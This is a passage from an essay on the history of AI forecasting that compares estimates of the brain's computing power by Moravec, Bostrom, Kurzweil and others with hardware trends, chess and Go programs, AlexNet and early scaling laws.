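The two methods' estimates may be closer than either man thought. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. But it lines more than half of the inside of an eyeball about 2.4 centimetres across, so its area is roughly ten square centimetres. At Moravec's thickness, the brain is about 3,000 times as large as the retina and needs about 3 million MIPS, which is within the range that Sandberg's neuron counts imply. The correction lowers Moravec's figure about thirtyfold, which is five doublings, or five to ten years at the rates he considered.

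### A byte for every synapse

Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately. Most of it seems to be in the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. A synapse can be in a number of distinguishable states, and Moravec supposed that these amount to about one byte. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain holds

$$10^{14} \text{ synapses} \times 1 \text{ byte} = 100 \text{ million megabytes},$$

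or one megabyte for each of its 100 million MIPS.

Computers had kept about the same ratio of memory to speed throughout their history. The earliest had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations a second. A medium-sized machine of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations a second, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s could reach a trillion of each. Dividing memory by speed gives roughly the time a computer takes to run through its whole memory once, which is one second at a megabyte per MIPS.

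Moravec considered the match a point in favour of his estimate of the brain's speed, but it is weak evidence. One byte is a round guess, although Sandberg thought that experience with neural models supported it. A memory estimate can also confirm a speed estimate only if brains must have the same ratio of memory to speed as computers. Moravec explained that computers keep to this ratio because people configure them to respond on a human time scale. Machines built for other purposes have different ratios. Audio and video processors have many more MIPS per megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras have far fewer.

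### From a brain to a year

Moravec also needed a price to turn 100 million MIPS into a date. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the machine's "brain". He had collected figures for 150 calculators and computers built between 1900 and 1997 and plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy. The amount rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and the doubling time kept shortening.

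A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, a millionth of what Moravec thought was needed to match the human brain. A millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings. Computers would reach that level in 2017 if their speed doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted the 2020s, so he assumed that computers would improve roughly as fast as they had in the 1980s, or faster.

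Moravec knew that many engineers expected progress in chips to slow down. They had expected it in the mid-1970s too, when a chip held about ten thousand components and its finest details were approaching 3 micrometres. Their articles listed obstacles such as impurities in the silicon and heat that the chip couldn't shed. The industry then overcame them with methods that research laboratories had developed years earlier. Moravec thought the warnings of 1996 would also prove wrong. He expected components that work by the interference of electron waves to be one replacement for ordinary transistors.

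Cheap computing power came from graphics chips instead. In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall had predicted that a machine of about Moravec's scale would cost $1,000 around 2020. Two years later, in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, he wrote that he hadn't accounted for these chips, which already offered a couple of trillion operations a second for about $500. At that price, the $10^{13}$ operations per second Moravec had asked for in *Mind Children* cost about $2,500 in 2009. That is peak speed, which graphics chips approach only on programs that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, as neural networks do.

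### How Moravec's forecast moved

Moravec described the history of his forecasts twice, first in the preface to his second book (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, 1998) and then in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The table combines these accounts with what he wrote when he made the forecasts.

| Forecast made | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Hardware expected |
|---|---|---|---|
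| Mid-1970s | $10^{12}$ | A million linked microprocessors | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | $10^{12}$ | A supercomputer | In about twenty years |
| 1988 | $10^{13}$ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | $10^{13}$ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | $10^{14}$ | A $1,000 personal computer | In the 2020s |

The 2010 date in Moravec's *Mind Children* was for hardware. He wrote that, on the existing trend, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. Later writers, including Yudkowsky in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, have sometimes described him as predicting strong AI for about 2010.

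Moravec expected intelligent machines to arrive later than the computing power they needed. *Mind Children* has the phrase "human equivalence in 40 years", which some readers take as a prediction of human-level AI in 2028, although the surrounding discussion is about computing power. A few pages later, Moravec described a robot that would work alongside people in half a century, around 2038. It would reason far better than a person and see and move about just as well. Reading him as predicting human-level AI for 2010 isn't absurd, since he believed that hardware set the pace, but it applies his date for the most expensive machine to a claim he made about cheap ones.

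Moravec slightly misremembered the book. In both the preface and the 2004 account, he gave the price of the personal computer as $10,000. The difference from the book's figure is a little over three doublings, or about five years at one doubling every 18 months.

The supercomputer forecast came true early, though nobody was using such machines for robotics. Moravec noted that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second.

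Between the mid-1970s and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, and his date for matching it moved about forty years later. The higher estimate accounts for at most thirteen of those years, because a hundredfold increase is less than seven doublings. The date moved mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay. He recalled that the first plan needed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, at a cost of a few billion dollars. (His 1976 essay had put the price of the finished machine at about $1 million in 1986, so he may have been remembering the cost of buying a million microprocessors straight away.) By the end of the 1970s he saw that nobody would fund such an effort, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely. Waiting for a $1,000 machine instead of a $1 million one takes ten more doublings.

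Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold from 1988 to 1998, but his date for a $1,000 machine hardly changed because prices had begun to fall faster. He attributed the rise to his switch from neuron counts to volume. This doesn't quite fit his published numbers, since 100 billion neurons are only a thousand times the retina's 100 million, which would have given $10^{12}$ rather than $10^{13}$. The top of Sandberg's range does give $10^{13}$.

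Moravec also used the brain comparison to date particular abilities. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described four generations of robots, each lasting a decade. The first would follow simple programs with about the brainpower of a reptile, and the second would learn like a small mammal. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulated world, perhaps with the intelligence of a monkey, and the fourth would reason like a human in the 2030s. In the preface, Moravec explained that he got this regular schedule by matching each animal's brain to steadily rising computer power. He also gave a reason to doubt the schedule, which is that our ancestors took 300 million years to become something like a lizard, 150 million more to become like a mouse, and then 70 million and 50 million for the last two steps. A schedule based only on brain size assumes that programmers will have each generation's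 software ready when its hardware arrives.

### Counting synapses

Other forecasters estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each, and then by the number of operations needed to represent what a synapse does in a second.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used $10^{11}$ neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal:

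$$10^{11} \times 5{,}000 \times 100 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}.$$

He rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations per second and treated it as an upper bound, with Moravec's $10^{14}$ as the lower one. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed $1.5 \times 10^{12}$. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. (The last two dates fit the unrounded product.) AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for equally powerful machines.

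Bostrom saw that the lower bound, $10^{14}$, assumed more knowledge than the upper one. It requires replacing groups of a thousand neurons with something that takes much less computation. Researchers might not be able to work out how to do this until someone had built a whole artificial brain they could study. In that case the first human-level machine would need hardware near the upper bound, and the lower bound would apply only to its successors.

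Bostrom therefore estimated separately when people would know enough about the brain. Brain tissue seems quite adaptable. When experimenters routed visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, the area became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom inferred that a brain might depend on a few learning rules and a fairly simple starting structure, and he offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. Estimating knowledge separately is better than leaving it out, but his attempt shows how hard knowledge is to forecast. He thought that backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network's connections by working backwards from its errors, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers later used it to train language models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

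The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly estimated $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, assuming 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years. Later, in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, he halved the figure to $10^{16}$ and expected $1,000 to buy it around 2020. Bostrom's unrounded figure is higher than Kurzweil's first one only because Bostrom assumed five times as many connections and two and a half times as much computation at each.

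Sandberg suggested counting cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons that may act as single units. He estimated that there are about $10^8$ columns and assumed that each connects to one percent of the others, making $10^{14}$ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, that comes to $10^{16}$ instructions per second, or $10^{10}$ MIPS, for the cortex. But his figure of 30 billion cells gives $3 \times 10^8$ columns. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, rounding down to $10^8$ lowered his answer by a factor of nine. Moravec rejected the whole approach because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful computation, depending on how the parts are arranged.

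The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the brain's energy supply to estimate a limit on its signalling. Along many nerve fibres, an impulse jumps about a millimetre at a time between gaps in the insulation, called nodes of Ranvier. In *Brain limits*, Merkle calculated that each jump uses $5 \times 10^{-15}$ joules, so a brain running on 10 watts can power at most $2 \times 10^{15}$ jumps a second. If each jump serves about one synapse, the brain can't power as many signals as Bostrom, Kurzweil and Sandberg assumed, but the limit rises in proportion to the number of synapses each jump serves. Merkle had to estimate the spacing of synapses indirectly because textbooks rarely gave it.

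The largest estimates come from attempts to copy a brain in detail. In 2005 a Swiss laboratory and IBM started the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 realistic neurons on a computer doing $22.8 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second. That is enough for a million columns, or 10 billion neurons. With the 100 billion neurons he had used in 1997, the estimate would be ten times larger.

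Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) studied brain emulation, which means running a software copy of a particular brain, and left open how much detail the copy would need. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, lists three of their levels of detail. Simulating a network of simplified neurons that send pulses needs $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts needs $10^{22}$, and adding the chemistry of metabolism needs $10^{25}$. Tracking individual molecules, the most detailed level for which the study gives a definite figure, needs $10^{43}$.

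### What the spread means in years

The last column of the table uses the formula $\Delta t = d \times \log_2 f$ to show how far each estimate moves the date from the one for Moravec's 1998 figure, if the price of the machine stays the same and computing power doubles every 18 months. The table includes Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, because Hall reported Minsky's view that existing processing power was already enough and used a top-end personal computer of 2007 to represent that power.

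| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Hardware date given | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as reported by Hall | Existing computers are enough | $10^{11}$ | Already available | 15 earlier |
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | $10^{13}$ | 2030 for $1,000 | 5 earlier |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | $10^{14}$ | 2020s for $1,000 | 0 |
| Merkle | Energy limit | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | None | 6 later |
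| Sandberg, 1998 | Links between cortical columns | $10^{16}$ | None | 10 later |
| Kurzweil | Synapses | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | About twenty years away for $1,000 | 11 later |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Synapses | $10^{17}$ | 2015 to 2024, best supercomputer | 15 later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simplified neurons | $10^{18}$ | 2019 or 2042 for $1 million | 20 later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrical behaviour of neurons | $10^{22}$ | 2033 or 2068 for $1 million | 40 later |
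| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Metabolism | $10^{25}$ | 2044 or 2087 for $1 million | 55 later |

Disagreements about the brain's anatomy explain little of the spread in these estimates. Estimates of neuron counts, synapse counts and firing rates each differ by about a factor of ten at most. Most of the spread comes from the forecasters' assumptions about how much of a brain's activity a machine has to reproduce. Moravec required only the same results, while the emulation estimates include progressively more of the mechanism. Somebody has to build a machine without the brain's chemistry to find out whether it can think, so better microscopes would not have settled the disagreement.

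How much researchers need to understand about the brain also depends on how much detail they simulate. Emulation needs an enormous computer, but its builders can copy a brain without understanding it, provided they can scan one and model its parts. An approach based on Moravec's estimate of $10^{14}$ needs much less computing but much more understanding. Each estimate is therefore the hardware requirement for a different state of knowledge, and choosing among them means predicting which state researchers will reach first.

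Kurzweil thought that even very large errors in his estimate of the brain's complexity were harmless. In a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil believed. Kurzweil replied that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen and a billionfold error by twenty-six. He was assuming that computing power doubles every ten or eleven months. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 1.7 years for recent AI chips, and at that rate the delays would be 17, 34 and 51 years.

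Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for this uncertainty by giving two dates for each level. The earlier date assumes that the computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, based on the trend for supercomputers, and the later one assumes every 6.4 years, based on ordinary computers. The two dates are 23 years apart for simplified neurons and 43 years apart for metabolism, which requires more computing and so gives an error in the growth rate more time to compound.

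Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, released in 2020, gives a rough check on the price forecasts. It sold for $699 at launch, with a peak speed of about $3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and up to four times that in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI programs often use. So $1,000 bought about $4 \times 10^{13}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Moravec's forecast of $10^{14}$ in the 2020s was about right, while Kurzweil's $10^{16}$ around 2020 was too high by a factor of roughly 60 to 230. A million dollars' worth of these cards fell short of the $10^{18}$ that Sandberg and Bostrom's faster trend gave for 2019, but came close enough that their later date of 2042 looks too pessimistic.

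None of these forecasters included the computing needed for learning. Moravec came closest when he suggested that the factory computers training his robots might be 1,000 times as powerful as the ones the robots carried. For a humanlike robot, that means a training machine of $10^{17}$ operations per second, the same as Bostrom's upper bound for running a brain. Moravec's dates were for the robot's computer. A training machine of that size at the same price would have come ten doublings later, although a manufacturer needs only one and can spend far more on it.

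Bostrom kept adding postscripts to his paper as the hardware arrived. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, which passed Moravec's figure for the brain within the period Bostrom had predicted. He added that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. His paper had outlined a case for superhuman AI by 2033, but in 2008 he put the probability at less than 50 percent.

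## 1990 to 2016: what machines could do as the hardware arrived

Moravec claimed that AI improves at the same pace as its researchers' computers. This was easier to check than his predicted dates for a machine brain, because by 1998 there were forty years of AI programs to compare with the computers that ran them.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI had disappointed people for most of that time, although computers had become vastly more powerful. Moravec argued that AI researchers had not benefited from the increase. Around 1960 they had some of the largest computers in existence, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. After that, spending on each machine fell about as fast as the price of computing power, so speeds stayed at about 1 MIPS. Moravec estimated that a typical AI computer cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s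 and $10,000 in the late 1980s. By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was as fast, and researchers had nothing cheaper to switch to. From then on, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec listed what computer vision could do at each speed.

| MIPS | Vision task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
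| 100 | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads |
| 1,000 | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is an extrapolation from programs that took an hour at 10 MIPS. Programs in other fields also seemed to improve as computers got faster. Programs that read printed text began to work well at about 10 MIPS, using hand-built detectors, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS it would have needed almost five years.

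Several fields improved within a few years of getting faster machines, which is hard to explain as coincidence alone. But the MIPS figures are for particular programs, and more efficient programs would need fewer MIPS. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec says that in 1992 his laboratory found ways to make three-dimensional maps with a hundredth of the computation. Without them, his own program would have needed about 100,000 MIPS instead of 1,000. At one doubling a year, hardware would have taken almost seven more years to reach that speed.

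Moravec's list also predicted the future poorly. He expected the first of his four generations of robots, with 5,000 MIPS, to do almost any simple chore by about 2010. The hardware arrived on time. In 2009 he said that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS (quoted in Grace, 2015). But nobody was selling a robot that could do the chores.

### Hanson's two objections

Hanson first asked whose computer determined how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest computer in AI, Moravec needed to show that nobody had been using much more than 1 MIPS. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, which linked thousands of small processors.

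In 1992, Moravec tried running his mapping program on a machine with 4,096 processors. He fitted the program to it in half a dozen ways, but the processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk. This is good evidence about robotics, though another kind of program might have suited the machine better.

Moravec also said that concentrating the equipment in a few laboratories would have caused a political row and cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that a tenth of the money, shared among a hundredth of the researchers, would give each of them ten times as much computing, so by Moravec's logic AI would progress faster after the cut.

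Moravec responded with a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a basic computer. The computer runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, full human-level AI needs $10^8$ MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings, so researchers with basic computers succeed in year 20. If each researcher has $m$ times as much computing, success comes in about year

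$$20 - \log_2 m.$$

| Researchers | Spent on each one's computer, per year | Full AI | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | Year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | Year 14 | 140 |

The first three columns are Moravec's, and the last multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years. (He assumed the remaining researchers would get their former colleagues' computers but not their salaries. Spending the salaries on hardware too would gain at most another year.) To finish in year 14, ten people would have to make every necessary discovery with less than a hundredth of the researcher-years available to the original thousand. Moravec didn't believe they could, because he expected progress to depend on trial and error, and on having enough people for some of them to get lucky.

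That undermines the claim he was defending, because the number of researchers then matters as well as their hardware. Hanson called the model a start and said it left out how many trials the work would take and how many successful trials a given number of researchers with given machines would produce each year. He pointed out that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day.

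Hanson's second objection was that Moravec had drawn his examples from fields where researchers already thought they needed faster computers. Moravec replied that human intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast processing. Hanson asked whether collecting that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, and Moravec never directly answered.

An earlier survey, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis on language programs that extract facts from news stories. A graduate student's program of 1979 got about 40 percent of the facts right, and the systems of some 35 years later scored in the mid-60s. Davis warned that the two scores came from different tests. Even so, the results show little sign that computers had become more than ten thousand times faster in the meantime. On the evidence available in 2013, Hanson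 was right to doubt that Moravec's examples were representative of AI as a whole.

### Chess, the best-measured case

Chess programs had faster hardware during the years at 1 MIPS because computer companies liked the publicity and lent programmers their best machines. Chess skill can also be measured reliably with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the available points.

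A traditional chess program tries each legal move, each reply and so on to a certain depth, then scores the positions it reaches. Looking one half-move deeper takes about six times as much computation. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, varying only the search depth. Grace reports that each extra half-move added about 200 rating points in the range from 1,400 to 2,000, or roughly 77 points for each doubling of speed. The gains were smaller above 2,000.

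Thompson later recalled using rough calculations from the early 1980s to estimate that a program searching 12 or 13 half-moves deep could compete for the world title. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, searched 14 half-moves deep on average. Thompson's forecast was close, and unlike Turing or Moravec, he had a working system to extrapolate from.

Even in chess, better programming must have supplied some of the improvement. By Moravec's account, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That averages about 82 points per doubling, slightly more than Thompson measured in the range where speed helped most. Speed helped less above 2,000, so speed alone would have produced a smaller rise.

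The hardware also improved faster than ordinary computers did. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists 50,000 positions a second for Deep Blue's ancestor in 1985 and 200 million for Deep Blue in 1997, which is a doubling every year. IBM achieved this by paying for chips that only analysed chess positions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found the same pattern across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Designers in these fields spent more on computing, so their computing power grew faster than hardware improved. A forecaster who plots only the price of computing will miss this extra growth.

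### A thirtieth of a brain

Moravec used Deep Blue to support his estimate for the brain. Chess programs on general-purpose computers averaged about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was doing the work of a computer with

$$2 \times 10^8 \text{ positions per second} \times 16{,}000 \text{ instructions} = 3.2 \times 10^{12}$$

instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS. His figure for the brain was 100 million MIPS, some thirty times as much. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess. Since man and machine played about equally well, he concluded that the match supported his estimate.

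The match gives very little support to Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because he had no separate measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. He got the figure of one-thirtieth after the match, by dividing his figure for Deep Blue by his figure for the brain, and then judged that it sounded reasonable. His 1988 figure for the brain would have given a third, and Kurzweil's $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations per second would have given about one part in 7,000. Nothing known about Kasparov rules out either. Moravec thought people do arithmetic at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which implies an efficiency of less than one part in $10^{14}$ for another task that brains did not evolve to do. With a range that wide, almost any result would have looked plausible. The match could have counted against his estimate only if Deep Blue had needed more than 100 million MIPS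 to win.

The figure of 3 million MIPS also describes Deep Blue's way of playing, and later programmers found much better ways.

### Modern programs on old machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke gave Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, less and less computation. It fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, which is about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor and about one forty-thousandth of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. By the reasoning that led Moravec to estimate that Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brain's capacity, the estimate would now be less than a millionth.

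The first measurement depended on converting between old speed ratings. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke instead used the number of positions Stockfish examines per second on actual old processors, and considered this version more realistic. By this measure, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 personal computer. Programs of the period didn't reach that level on personal computers until about 2006, so better software had the same effect as about nine years of hardware progress.

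Counting positions avoids the conversion. At about three minutes a move, Deep Blue examined some 36 billion positions before each move. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 2,802 with about 68,000 positions a move and 2,977 with about 137,000, while Kasparov's was around 2,850. Stockfish therefore needed roughly 400,000 times fewer positions than Deep Blue to reach Kasparov's level. The comparison is approximate because computer and human ratings come from different pools of players, but only a very large mismatch between the two scales would change the conclusion. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* recounts an example from outside the laboratory, a phone with a 528-MHz processor that was playing at grandmaster level in 2009.

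In 2007 McCarthy wrote that programmers who understood the game's mechanisms better would need far less computation. He was right for chess. Yet in the same article he said that beating a world champion by brute force and known methods took examining 200 million positions a second. People easily mistake the computation one machine used for the amount the task requires.

The experiments show that a 1990s computer could run a champion-level program, but not that anyone could have written the program on one. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that some of the knowledge in modern programs came from large computers, and asked experimenters to exclude it where they could. McCarthy's slow run of a vision program had the same limitation.

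Christiano also pointed out that part of the advantage of newer programs is that they are better suited to bigger machines, so the measured improvement depends on the level of play. hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish in fast games. The old version needed 32 times as much computation to match the new one. Good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast over the same eight years, which accounted for 30 to 50 percent of the gain in rating. Extra speed also helps less as programs improve. In hippke's table for Stockfish 8, halving the computation lowered the rating by 335 points at the bottom of the range and by 14 at the top.

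### Go

The search method that worked for chess did not work well for Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, which allows far too many possible moves for a program to search them all to a useful depth. In 1998 Duch cited Go as a game that needed more than computing speed. In 2007 McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness".

Faster hardware did help Go programs. Grace found that a mid-range program won about 65 percent of its games against a copy with half the computing power, a gain at least as large as in chess. But Go programs started from much further behind. They improved by roughly one stone of handicap (the weaker player's head start) a year, though unevenly. In one series of matches, the handicap programs needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, then didn't change for three years.

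Part of the improvement came from a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it and counting the wins. Communications of the ACM reported that this brought programs close to the best professionals on a small 9-by-9 board and made them decent opponents for experienced players on the full board. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) thought in *Go-bot, go* that programs using randomness this way might finally master Go.

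AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. It combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), experts had expected that a program would need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional.

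One hardware forecast did get the date right. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, predicted that brute force would produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years. *Cracking Go*, a Slashdot post by prostoalex, quotes his guess that a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. AlphaGo reached champion level within the ten years, but it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. Because AlphaGo didn't rely on the brute force Hsu expected, his correct date is weak evidence for his forecasting method.

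It is hard to say how much of AlphaGo's advance came from hardware. AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in its match against Fan Hui, while programs at a computer Go event eleven months earlier ran on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued that hardware had been critical and that AlphaGo was perhaps only a few years ahead of the trend. He thought forecasters should have expected a jump once a company put so much more effort, data and computing into Go. However, *performance trends in ai* (2017) notes that exponentially more hardware gave AlphaGo only a roughly linear gain in rating, or less.

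The price of running a Go program gave little warning of AlphaGo because most of the computation had moved into training. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo, a later neural-network program, plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core with almost no search, and that older programs couldn't reach this level even on large clusters of computers. The commenter thought the improvement came mainly from new hardware that made it practical to train such networks.

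### When brain-level hardware arrived

Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer belonging to a nuclear weapons laboratory, had passed Moravec's figure for the brain by June 2005, before Bostrom noted its speed that October. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), a list of the fastest supercomputers, shows it at 136.8 trillion FLOP/s. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) shows that by November it had doubled in size and reached 280.6 trillion. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described it as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain.

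Instructions and floating-point operations are not quite the same, but Grace used a conversion from Sandberg and Bostrom to estimate that 100 million MIPS corresponds to about $3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. By that estimate, Japan's Earth Simulator passed 100 million MIPS in 2002.

The date when machines become cheap depends on the price chosen as the threshold. Moravec chose $1,000, but Grace calculated that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, far less than it would need to cost to save an employer money. She thought someone would build an AI once the hardware cost $1 million. By her figures, enough hardware cost about $90,000 to buy in 2015, or $3 an hour to use, and prices were falling tenfold every four years. At that rate, the price would have fallen below $1 million in about 2011 and would reach $1,000 in about 2023, slightly later than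 the graphics card of 2020 did.

| Hardware for $3 \times 10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations per second | Date | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| The largest supercomputer | 2002 to 2005 | Play chess at champion level on a personal computer; play Go badly |
| A $1 million machine | About 2011 | Win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*; recognise objects in photographs unreliably |
| $3 an hour | 2015 | Classify photographs about as well as people in a standard test; beat a Go professional |
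| A $1,000 machine | About 2020 | Write fluent text, with elementary mistakes in reasoning |

Human-level AI did not arrive on any of these dates. Grace had pointed out that if people were sure they had passed brain-level hardware uneventfully, they could rule out the idea that hardware was overwhelmingly important. But they couldn't be sure, because by other estimates of the brain's computing power, matching it in 2015 would have cost as much as a trillion dollars an hour. The absence of human-level AI is still evidence against Moravec's combination of a low hardware requirement and software that arrives with the hardware.

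### AlexNet

The clearest case of hardware arriving before the method to use it is AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. In a 2012 contest, its five guesses missed the right label for 15 percent of photographs, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. Earlier that decade, computer vision had seemed to stop improving. Davis wrote in 2012 that the best vision and language software "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities", and he later cited Hinton's success as a startling exception.

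Krizhevsky trained the network in less than a week on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The main ideas were old, as researchers had been using backpropagation to train similar networks to read handwritten digits since 1989. But OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* notes that machine-learning researchers seldom used graphics chips before 2012.

Training AlexNet took about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. At its benchmark speed, Blue Gene/L could have done that in half an hour in 2005, and the fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have done it in about four days. Real programs run slower than benchmarks, but both runs would have been feasible even at a tenth of the speed. So the hardware for a single run existed at least seven years before AlexNet, and perhaps fifteen. The right program didn't exist yet, and neither did the training set of more than a million hand-labelled photographs.

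The answer is different if we ask, as Moravec did, which machines researchers actually had. At 500 MIPS, the speed he gave for an AI program's computer in 1998, one AlexNet training run would have taken about 32 years, even if every instruction performed one FLOP. If that speed had kept doubling every year, the run would have taken a week by about 2009, three years before AlexNet. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also needed many runs to find a design that worked, and nobody would have given them that many on a weapons laboratory's supercomputer. For AlexNet, the computer a researcher could use every day was a much better guide to timing than the largest computer in the world.

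AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, came five years after AlexNet and used about 300,000 times as much training compute. Blue Gene/L would have needed about 17 years to train it, so anyone who had thought of the method in 2005 would have had to wait for faster hardware.

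## 2017 to 2026: predicting a model's performance from its training compute

In the 1970s Ken Thompson could measure how much extra search improved chess play because his program could play, at least weakly, at any search depth. Researchers in language and vision had a different program for each task, and few of those programs improved on a larger machine. That changed after the Transformer appeared in 2017. Developers train a Transformer language model to predict the next token of ordinary text, and nearly the same code will train a model with a thousand parameters or a hundred billion. They can therefore train a series of small models, plot error against size, and extend the line to predict the error of a larger model before building it. Joel Hestness and colleagues had already published regularities of this kind for neural networks in 2017.

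### A formula for the error

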